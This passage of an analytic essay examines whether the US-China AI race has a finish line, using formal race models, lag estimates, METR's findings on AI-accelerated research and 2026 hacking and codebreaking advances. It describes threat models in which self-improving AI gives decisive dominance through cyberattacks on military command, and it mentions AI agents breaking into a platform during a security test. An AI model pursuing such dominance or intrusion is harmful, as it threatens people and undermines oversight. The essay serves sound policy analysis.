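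The assumption of fixed plans is convenient but doubtful for governments that watch each other closely. When rivals respond to the current state of the contest, they may hold back a little. Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2010), in *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation*, found that two sides fighting over a common stock can partly cooperate without any agreement. The sides cooperated more when they were patient and when fighting was a less effective way to take from the stock.

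### Reciprocity when the rivalry may end

Restraint between rivals usually depends on the prospect of retaliation. In a simple model, each side decides every year whether to hold back or press ahead. Holding back might mean doing more safety testing or not building a weapon. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both press ahead, each gets 1. If only one presses ahead, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In any single year, a side gets more points by pressing ahead, whatever its rival does.

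Repetition changes this if each side threatens to press ahead forever once the other has done so. A side that breaks the arrangement gains 2 in the first year and then loses 2 in every later year. Restraint is worth keeping if the discount factor, which is what a dollar next year is worth today, is at least 0.5.

Suppose that each year there is some chance that the rivalry ends for good. Next year's payoffs then matter only if the rivalry continues, so each side multiplies the discount factor by the chance that it does. If the factor is 0.9, restraint still holds when the yearly chance of ending is as high as about 44 percent. Rivals who both expected the contest to end within ten years could still cooperate, as long as they did not know the date. If they knew which year was the last, neither would hold back in that year. Neither could then be punished for pressing ahead the year before,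 so neither would hold back then either, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year.

The 44 percent figure applies when the race simply stops, with no prize. In a threshold race, the end brings a prize, and pressing ahead improves a side's chance of winning it. Suppose the sides would have equal chances at the prize if they behaved alike in the final year, but a side that pressed ahead alone would take all of it. If the race has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, restraint survives a prize of up to about 130. At 20 percent the limit falls to about 31, roughly ten years' worth of mutual restraint, and at 30 percent it falls to about 9. A decisive strategic advantage would surely be worth more than that to either government. Restraint can therefore survive if the finish line is distant or the prize is modest, but probably not if both sides think a large prize is close.

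### Patent races and the value of a lead

The threshold race comes from the economics of patents, where the first inventor takes most of the reward. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, studied firms that keep paying for research until one of them succeeds. Their formula reduces to the one above if each dollar buys the same chance of discovery and there are no fixed costs. They instead assumed diminishing returns, which give each firm a sensible limit on spending, and found that a firm spends more when it faces more competition. A year earlier, Glenn Loury had found the opposite for firms that commit their whole research budget at the start, so changing when firms pay can reverse the result.

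In these early models, past research does not affect a firm's current chance of success, so no firm is ever ahead. The threshold race above has the same limitation, which is serious because the sprinters' argument depends on a small head start growing over time.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modeled races in which a firm's past research affects its chance of success. In their first example, the chance of discovery rises with experience, and the prize is too small to support two firms that both keep going until one succeeds. Under these conditions, a firm that starts even slightly late drops out at once, because the leader can always stay ahead. Both firms know that the follower will have to give up eventually, so the follower saves money by leaving immediately.

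This result no longer holds when the follower can overtake. If research has two stages, a follower may get lucky in the first and become the favorite. It may also catch up if the leader learns of its progress only after a delay. One can infer little about who will win from the size of a lead without knowing how hard it is to overtake.

Followers may even work harder than leaders. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) models a race in which a firm's knowledge improves its chances but can also fade. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can rely on it and ease off, so the follower eventually spends more than the leader. Doraszelski mentions the Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera challenged it in 1998. The follower may work less than the leader early in the race, but only if each addition to knowledge is worth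 more than the last. The sprinters expect a similar effect from AI that helps design better AI, so their argument depends on how strong that effect is.

### Models of AI races

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which has a finish line but does not include time. Several teams each have a randomly drawn level of capability and choose how careful to be. A team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. How much each team minds losing depends on "enmity", which runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

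When two teams are fully hostile (an enmity of 1) and the possible range of capability is as wide as the range of safety, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance to zero, because winning is no longer worth any extra risk. If the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety.

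Later work by The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several coauthors made the distance to the goal a variable. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams working toward supremacy in some area of AI over a number of rounds. Each round offers a small market, and the last one brings a large prize. Careful teams pay for safety. Reckless teams skip it and move faster, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Reciprocating teams start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move. Teams tend to imitate those that do well, so successful behavior spreads.

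In Han and colleagues' main example, each round's market is worth 4, the final prize is worth 10,000 and reckless teams move one and a half times as fast as careful ones. If the goal is 100 rounds away, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the market, so success depends almost entirely on speed. Careful teams would do better as a group whenever recklessness carries more than a 33 percent risk of disaster, but careful behavior spreads only when the risk is above 78 percent. Between those levels, the reckless strategy takes over even though everyone would prefer a careful race. Han and colleagues see a case for regulation in this range.

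If the goal is a million rounds away, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round, and careful and reciprocating teams usually prevail. In such a long race, teams may be more cautious than is good for society when the risk of disaster is fairly low, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking. They also found that speed matters most when the goal is near, and the chance of getting caught matters most when the goal is far away.

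The paper's payoff table makes reciprocity look better than it should because it leaves out the disaster risk that reciprocating teams face in rounds when they copy an opponent's reckless behavior. According to the table, with no monitoring and a distant goal, reciprocating teams beat reckless ones once the risk of disaster exceeds 25 percent. Including the missing risk raises that threshold to 50 percent. This is still well below the 78 percent threshold for a nearby goal, so the main finding still holds.

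Human players also respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money immediately, but built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Unsafe behavior depended on early choices, the opponent's actions, fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk. The behavior of volunteers is weak evidence of how governments would act, but the result fits the theory that a reckless rival makes others more likely to take risks.

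In the newest models, rivals face a shared danger instead of a finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can develop AI at any speed from zero to full. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than full-speed development. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Neither firm can win outright, but each earns more when its own AI improves and less when its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China.

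If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research, and permanent racing is no longer stable. In between, both outcomes are possible. In one example from this middle range, firms that start level each gain about 16 percent more if both keep pace with safety research than if both race. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing does slightly worse than if it had raced. So even without a finish line, both firms can end up in a race that neither wants.

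Pacing is possible because each firm can see when the other speeds up and can respond. A delay in seeing a rival's progress weakens this, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build up a lead before the rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, joint pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh see value in outside evaluators who track progress inside the firms.

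In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, while in a continuing contest it makes restraint easier. This is mostly because each team in their model chooses only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt it to take more risk. In a continuing contest, a side can use the same knowledge to match its rival's restraint or punish its rival for racing. Whether the United States and China should want to see each other's progress therefore depends partly on whether they will have time to respond.

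Trust also affects whether rivals stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good, and further progress carries a risk of disaster for both. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic that never stops. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes, but if it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Better monitoring can briefly make things worse, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for that news, and if both wait, neither stops.

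*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a darker conclusion with a model that also has no finish line. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows progress, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. But when two equal countries advance together, their measured security falls only if the multiple is greater than one, meaning that a unit of rival capability hurts a country more than a unit of its own helps. If the multiple is less than one, both become more secure by this measure as they race, and the harm comes from the neglected safety work, which the measure leaves out. The measure also covers only the present, so neither country can reward the other for restraint or punish it for racing.

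### What the models leave out

Nearly all these models have two similar players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two states racing to AGI, acknowledges that the real race may also include private companies and smaller states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. More players usually make restraint harder, as Han and colleagues found, because a single reckless team can win the race.

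Treating the two sides as equal is also a strong assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that can race toward superintelligence or pause, therefore includes the size of the lead. A country in front may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

The players are also far more decisive than real governments. They know their own payoffs, and most respond at once, without the delays that Marshall expected of large organizations. Such delays matter because a threat to retaliate deters little if the rival expects the responsible ministry to take four years to carry it out.

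The two models also leave out copying, probably their most important omission for AI. Suppose that in the continuing contest, half of every unit a side builds also reaches its rival through published research, open-weight models, hired engineers or theft. With the faster rate of wear, each side's yearly spending falls from 21.9 to about 7.3, because part of what it spends now funds its rival's progress. A government might respond with secrecy, or it might let the other side go first.

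The models also don't account for AI enlarging what the sides are competing over. In the continuing contest, v is fixed, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If AI made both economies much richer, a country could lose some of its share and still be far better off. Both models also represent each country as the owner of a single stock of capability, so they leave out diffusion.

Each of these models assumes either that there is a finish line or that there isn't. The threshold race assumes that the chance of success per dollar never changes and that the winner keeps the prize for good. Sprinters dispute the constant chance of success, while marathoners dispute the permanent prize. Neither dispute can be settled with equations, but the time followers have taken to match the leader's past AI models is some evidence about how long a prize might last.

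## Whether AI has a finish line

AI would have a finish line if some capability let its first owner stay ahead for good. This could happen if AI sped up its own improvement so much that a rival never caught up. It could also happen if AI gave its first owner a power that settled the contest before a rival acquired it, such as the ability to disable the rival's weapons.

### How a short lead could become permanent

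The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defined it as an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, summarizing the argument that AI could provide such an advantage. In Wang's summary, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, might cripple a rival's military command through cyberattacks, or keep improving itself until no rival could match its owner's science. Past a certain point, an AI might need only weeks or hours to become superintelligent.

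A hypothetical example shows why a short lead could then matter so much. Suppose AI does most AI research, and the amount it can do doubles every year. A company seven months ahead can do about 1.5 times as much research as its rival. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same seven-month lead lets it do 128 times as much. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

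Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a careful version of this argument in a January 2025 essay on export controls. He wrote that a temporary lead might become a durable one because AI can eventually help build smarter AI. He linked this possibility to chips, since a rival without enough computing power could not speed up its own research in the same way. His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposed that allied democracies build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. The allies would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior military.

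Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, he wrote that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar program of data centers and power supply. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. This financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not make it wrong.

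Some capabilities could also give a country an advantage as soon as it acquires them. A country that learned to break its rival's encryption could read every message it had already intercepted and stored. If the rival learned to do the same six months later, it would not get its secrets back. An attack that disabled a rival's military command would be more extreme, because the rival might never get the chance to respond in kind. In such cases even a lead of a few weeks could matter, whether or not AI was improving itself.

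### How the idea reached the Pentagon

People in Washington worried about an AI race with China before they worried about a finish line. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defense contractors and officials began to warn about falling behind. That year, according to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of federal dollars to match it. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

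The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After that release, three ideas became popular among officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these ideas made chip controls look like a way to decide the contest. If having AGI first didn't bring lasting dominance, the controls would only slow China down for a while, and officials would have to weigh that benefit against the cost to American chip companies.

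President Trump's administration continued to describe AI as a race, but its officials disagreed about what winning meant. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had effectively proved it wrong. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. This is a contest for market share, and a country that wins it can lose its lead within a few years.

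Other officials still spoke as if speed would decide the competition. In November 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in scientific research. The order placed the United States in a "decisive race", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

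On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain" (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

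The renamed Pentagon office runs the same programs as before, although its new name sounds like Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. Vincent (2026) noted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term does not mark a technical milestone or change existing AI regulations. Under the order, an ordinary chatbot counts as super intelligence. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the old term in early December. The new name is therefore weak evidence that Pentagon officials expect a threshold. Hegseth's willingness to accept more risk for speed is better evidence.

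### Why a lead might not last

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the idea of a finish line in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that a country can win the contest permanently only if it uses its lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten the rival into lasting submission. A government that plans to win in this sense is planning for war or coercion, and they think it should say so. Amodei's 2024 proposal partly fits this description because it combined economic rewards with the threat of a stronger military.

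Such a plan could also fail against a nuclear power. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so cyberattacks could not easily disable them. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack first. The leader would need an advantage large enough to remove the rival's ability to retaliate, and to be almost certain that it had done so.

The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. The United States had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own. Dan Wang concludes that America probably could not keep superintelligence to itself either. Chinese laboratories are behind, but not by years, so an American advantage would have to be decisive almost immediately. Roggeveen replies that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built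 the bomb first. Being first mattered much more to countries already at war than to the Cold War rivals, which both ended up with the bomb.

AI may also be easier to copy than a bomb. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Companies can also copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

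Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Both technologies depend on factories, large investments and practical skills that are hard to write down. AI models are easier to copy, but the chips that run them are not. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies controlled about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. If AI research comes to depend mainly on how many AI systems a country can run as researchers, that difference could preserve a lead that would otherwise be lost to copying.

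Kahl nevertheless expects neither country to win outright. He thinks the most likely outcome is that America leads in the most advanced models and services while China leads in cheaper models abroad and in AI for factories and machines. A slow government could also waste a lead in models. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre observed in July 2025 that American security agencies bought technology slowly and did not get early access to the newest models. If an army needs two years to put a new model to use and its rival matches the model in seven months, the army gets no head start.

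The argument from copying has a gap, however. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, and o1 helped DeepSeek because OpenAI had released it. A laboratory that thought it was close to a threshold could withhold its best model and use it only for research. Its rivals would then have to rely on spies, hired engineers or their own discoveries. Arbel and Tokson think espionage would often succeed, because security at American AI companies is often too weak to stop foreign governments. They may be right, but the speed with which rivals copied released models is little evidence that espionage would work.

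### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how long Chinese models took to match the scores of American models. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every leading model in that period was American.

For 2026, Epoch AI has a similar figure for open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Between January and May, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models, which only their owners can run, by an average of four months and 8 points in score. At the pace Epoch AI measured for leading models after September 2024, 14 points a year, seven months of progress also comes to about 8 points. The followers may therefore have been no closer in ability than before, and the lag in months could have shrunk because the leaders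 covered those 8 points faster. However, the two comparisons include different models, and one large release could distort the average.

Even the lag in months depends on the method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an August 2026 essay, describes three ways of measuring it. Suppose American models score 148 in March and 153 in August, and a Chinese model scores 150 in October. The Chinese model is seven months behind the American model just below it and two months behind the one just above it. A smooth line through the American scores reaches 150 in May, which gives a lag of five months. The essay favors the smooth line because companies release models in steps while their research advances more steadily.

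Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in spring 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 percent. Percentages make the gap look smaller when both sides approach the top of a test. If the leader scores 98 and the follower 95, the difference is about 3 percent, even if the leader reached 95 a year earlier.

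By contrast, the most recent estimate, reported on 27 November 2026 in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), was that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. The reasons included American export controls, Chinese chip technology that was still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. Given all these figures, four to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for released models in 2026. The lag behind the best American models, including unreleased ones, is probably longer, because American companies use stronger models internally before releasing them.

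The lag would also change if America slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese ability into what China produces with its own chips, people and data, and what it gets from America through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If most of it came from America, Chinese progress would slow when American progress did, and America might keep most of its lead during a pause. If most of it was homegrown, China could use the pause to catch up. The usual figures for the lag do not separate these two sources.

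Falling prices also help followers. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs the leader $1 million would cost about $220,000 seven months later, when an average follower can do it too. But the leader's costs fall just as fast, so it can run many more copies of its older models while it builds new ones. The low price of Chinese models also puts commercial pressure on American companies, but that is a separate matter from who leads.

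### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on self-improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers.

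Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

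METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

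Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic said the speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The redactions make the study less useful as public evidence, but METR took no payment from Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

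METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that extending the trend would lead in less than a year to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without much human help. That is possible, but one doubling does not show that another will follow. Early automation might have covered the easiest parts of the work, such as writing code, and left parts that are harder to speed up, such as waiting for large training runs to finish.

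Arbel and Tokson doubted in May that self-improvement could produce a durable lead, because most technologies give diminishing returns. METR's findings weaken this argument, at least for the coming year. Arbel and Tokson's second argument, that a follower that reaches the same stage will speed up too, is stronger.

Whether that reply works depends on whether Chinese research speeds up too. Suppose China is seven months behind when AI doubles the pace of American research. If Chinese research also doubles its pace when it reaches the same level of AI, the lag stays at seven months but represents twice as much progress. If Chinese research never speeds up, the lag grows to nine and a half months after one year and fifteen and a half after two. Which case applies depends mostly on whether China has enough chips to run large numbers of AI researchers. A lag that rose from four months to nine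 during 2026 would fit the second case, but export controls and less distillation could have had the same effect without any self-improvement.

### Hacking and codebreaking in 2026

Hacking is the clearest recent case where being first had immediate value. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at breaking into software. The company gave it to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, putting it about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them.

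Anthropic's selected partners had Mythos's hacking ability to themselves for about two months. On 9 June the company released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards against hacking. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, as METR reported in August. This suggests that a second American company had powerful hacking agents within about three months, although the exact gap is uncertain because the two companies' models did not face the same test. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, ordinary progress would have produced similar ability by about November.

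The American government tried to turn such short leads into a lasting benefit. A June 2026 order encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The period was 90 days in earlier drafts. A month is enough to fix some flaws, and they stay fixed even after attackers get the same model. An attacker's advantage lasts until the victim fixes the flaw, which may take a day or several years, depending on who runs the system.

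The public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, a test of codebreaking, was broken twice in September 2026. Researchers try to split these large numbers into their prime factors, and splitting one would break an encryption key of the same size. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. On 3 September Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of an AI agent, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one, PostQuantum.com reported that month. Lu held the record only briefly, partly because both projects adapted software that was already public.

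More serious discoveries may stay secret for longer. By December Anthropic and OpenAI had told the American government about unpublished weaknesses in current cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December the companies said they had restricted access to the findings. US officials urged a faster switch to new systems but saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Anyone who had stored old encrypted messages and could exploit such a weakness could read them, and later repairs would not undo that. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned that month that no one should assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

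It is too early to say how long this advantage will last. That depends partly on how soon China makes the same discoveries, but also on replacing encryption across banks, phones and armed forces, which takes years and leaves old messages exposed. So a country that is first by a few months could gain a great deal of intelligence, but it would still face its rival's armed forces, factories and nuclear weapons. Neither the hacking nor the codebreaking advances of 2026 gave the United States anything close to a decisive strategic advantage over China.

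### Fast progress without a finish line

In 2025 many supporters of the marathon view expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Webster's marathoners, for example, doubted that AGI would arrive by 2030. In July 2025 Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* described AI as error-prone and its business model as unproven. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the length of the tasks AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The essay predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but in October METR found that progress at Anthropic, by a different measure, had sped up.

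Experts who followed the laboratories closely also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Anyone who favored the marathon view because AI progress seemed to be slowing now has much less reason to be confident in it. AGI by 2030 looks considerably more likely than it did when Webster wrote.

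The marathoners' doubts about a lasting lead have held up better. The same Axios article said that new methods spread quickly through the industry, so even a lead of a year or two would mean little. Despite the acceleration, Chinese companies matched released American models within months in 2026. An analyst who predicted in 2025 that AI would advance slowly and that neither country would pull away from the other was wrong about the speed but has so far been right about the lead.

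Fast progress makes a lead more valuable, but it does not prevent the rival from reaching the same level later. If AI improved a thousandfold in a few months and then reached a limit, a follower seven months behind would reach that limit seven months later. The leader would have a large advantage until then and none afterward. To make the advantage permanent, the leader would have to use those months to do something the follower could not reverse, such as disabling the follower's weapons or cutting off its supply of chips. If progress did not slow, the leader could keep a growing advantage, but the follower would also keep gaining abilities, including the ability to defend itself.

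AI could have a finish line even if progress were slow. A system that could locate every enemy submarine might take twenty years to build and still give its owner a decisive advantage on the day it worked. Evidence of a finish line would have to be more specific than high test scores. It could be a gap between leader and follower that kept growing even though the follower had plenty of chips and money, or a capability that the leader could benefit from within weeks and whose effects the follower could not undo.

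Public tests may not show either sign in time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a company used its strongest models only for its own research, published scores could show a steady gap of a few months while the real gap grew.

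## Comparative advantage in AI: invention and adoption

A country whose lead in AI models lasts only months has to keep paying for new ones to stay ahead. It can't spend that money on getting existing models into hospitals, factories and government offices. Comparative advantage is a way to think about this choice. A country has a comparative advantage in an activity if it gives up less of other things than its rival does for each unit of result. It can have a comparative advantage even in an activity it does worse than its rival.

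Suppose that $1 billion buys the United States either 10 units of AI research or 4 units of adoption, and buys China either 6 or 3.5. In this invented example, the United States is better at both. But it gives up 2.5 units of research for each extra unit of adoption, while China gives up only about 1.7. China therefore has a comparative advantage in adoption, and the United States has one in research.

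| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Research from $1 billion | 10 | 6 |
| Adoption from $1 billion | 4 | 3.5 |
| Research given up for one unit of adoption | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Cost of matching $1 billion of the rival's research | $0.60 billion | $1.67 billion |
| Cost of matching $1 billion of the rival's adoption | $0.88 billion | $1.14 billion |

If the two countries were trading partners, they would specialize. China could move $2 billion from research to adoption and the United States $1.5 billion the other way, and together they would produce 3 more units of research and 1 more of adoption to share. Rivals do not share, so a strategist cares more about the last two rows of the table, which show that the United States can match a Chinese dollar of research for 60 cents but needs 88 cents to match a dollar of adoption. American planners would therefore prefer to compete in research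 and Chinese planners in adoption, in line with Marshall's advice to steer a rivalry toward one's own strengths.

The advice depends on what each activity is worth. If a unit of adoption is worth two units of research, $1 billion buys the United States research worth 10 or adoption worth 8, and buys China research worth 6 or adoption worth 7. Each country should then put its next billion into its comparative advantage. If a unit of adoption is worth three units of research, both countries should put the money into adoption, although only China has a comparative advantage in it. Both countries also need some research and some adoption. If a country's strength were its research multiplied by its adoption, it would do best to split its money equally, whatever its comparative advantage.

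Copying matters even more. Research crosses borders easily, while a trained workforce or a hospital that has reorganized its records around AI stays where it is. If half of American research reached China and no Chinese research reached the United States, $1 billion of American research would widen the gap by only 5 units, and China could erase that gain for about $0.83 billion. The United States would then gain more ground by spending on adoption, even though its comparative advantage is in research. With these figures, adoption becomes the better choice once about 31 percent of American research leaks.

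### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments badly underestimate the value of adoption. He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and can change work in many industries. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that these technologies have an impact only when many sectors develop complementary technologies. Electric motors, for example, helped factories most after owners rearranged their machines, which no longer had to stand along a single drive shaft.

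In Ding's theory, a country that spreads such a technology widely becomes more productive across its whole economy. If it keeps this up for decades, it outgrows its rivals, and the growth pays for military and diplomatic power. Being the inventor matters less because inventions spread across borders. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) cited an estimate that 93 percent of productivity gains in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. Countries differ in how many ordinary engineers and technicians can adapt an invention to a brewery, a shipyard or a small machine shop.

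In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) supports the theory with economic history. Ding sides with historians who attribute Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 more to the use of iron machinery in many trades than to the usual explanation, that British inventors transformed the cotton industry. Britain's rivals had superior advanced schools for scientists and engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes and similar associations that taught applied mechanics to a much wider public.

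The United States overtook Britain in a similar way between about 1870 and 1914. Its manufacturers used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, though the country did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Land-grant colleges and technical institutes trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and common standards for screw threads and other parts made their skills easier to use elsewhere. American universities also created a shared professional language for chemical engineers, who took it into glassmaking, food processing and oil refining. UBS's summary of Ding's book gives his third case as computing, in which the United States outpaced Japan.

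The Soviet Union is his main example of a "diffusion deficit", in which a country innovates well but spreads its innovations poorly. Analysts who focused on Soviet inventions after the Second World War overestimated the country's technological strength. They would have made the same mistake in a net assessment if they had counted research institutes but not how many factories used their results.

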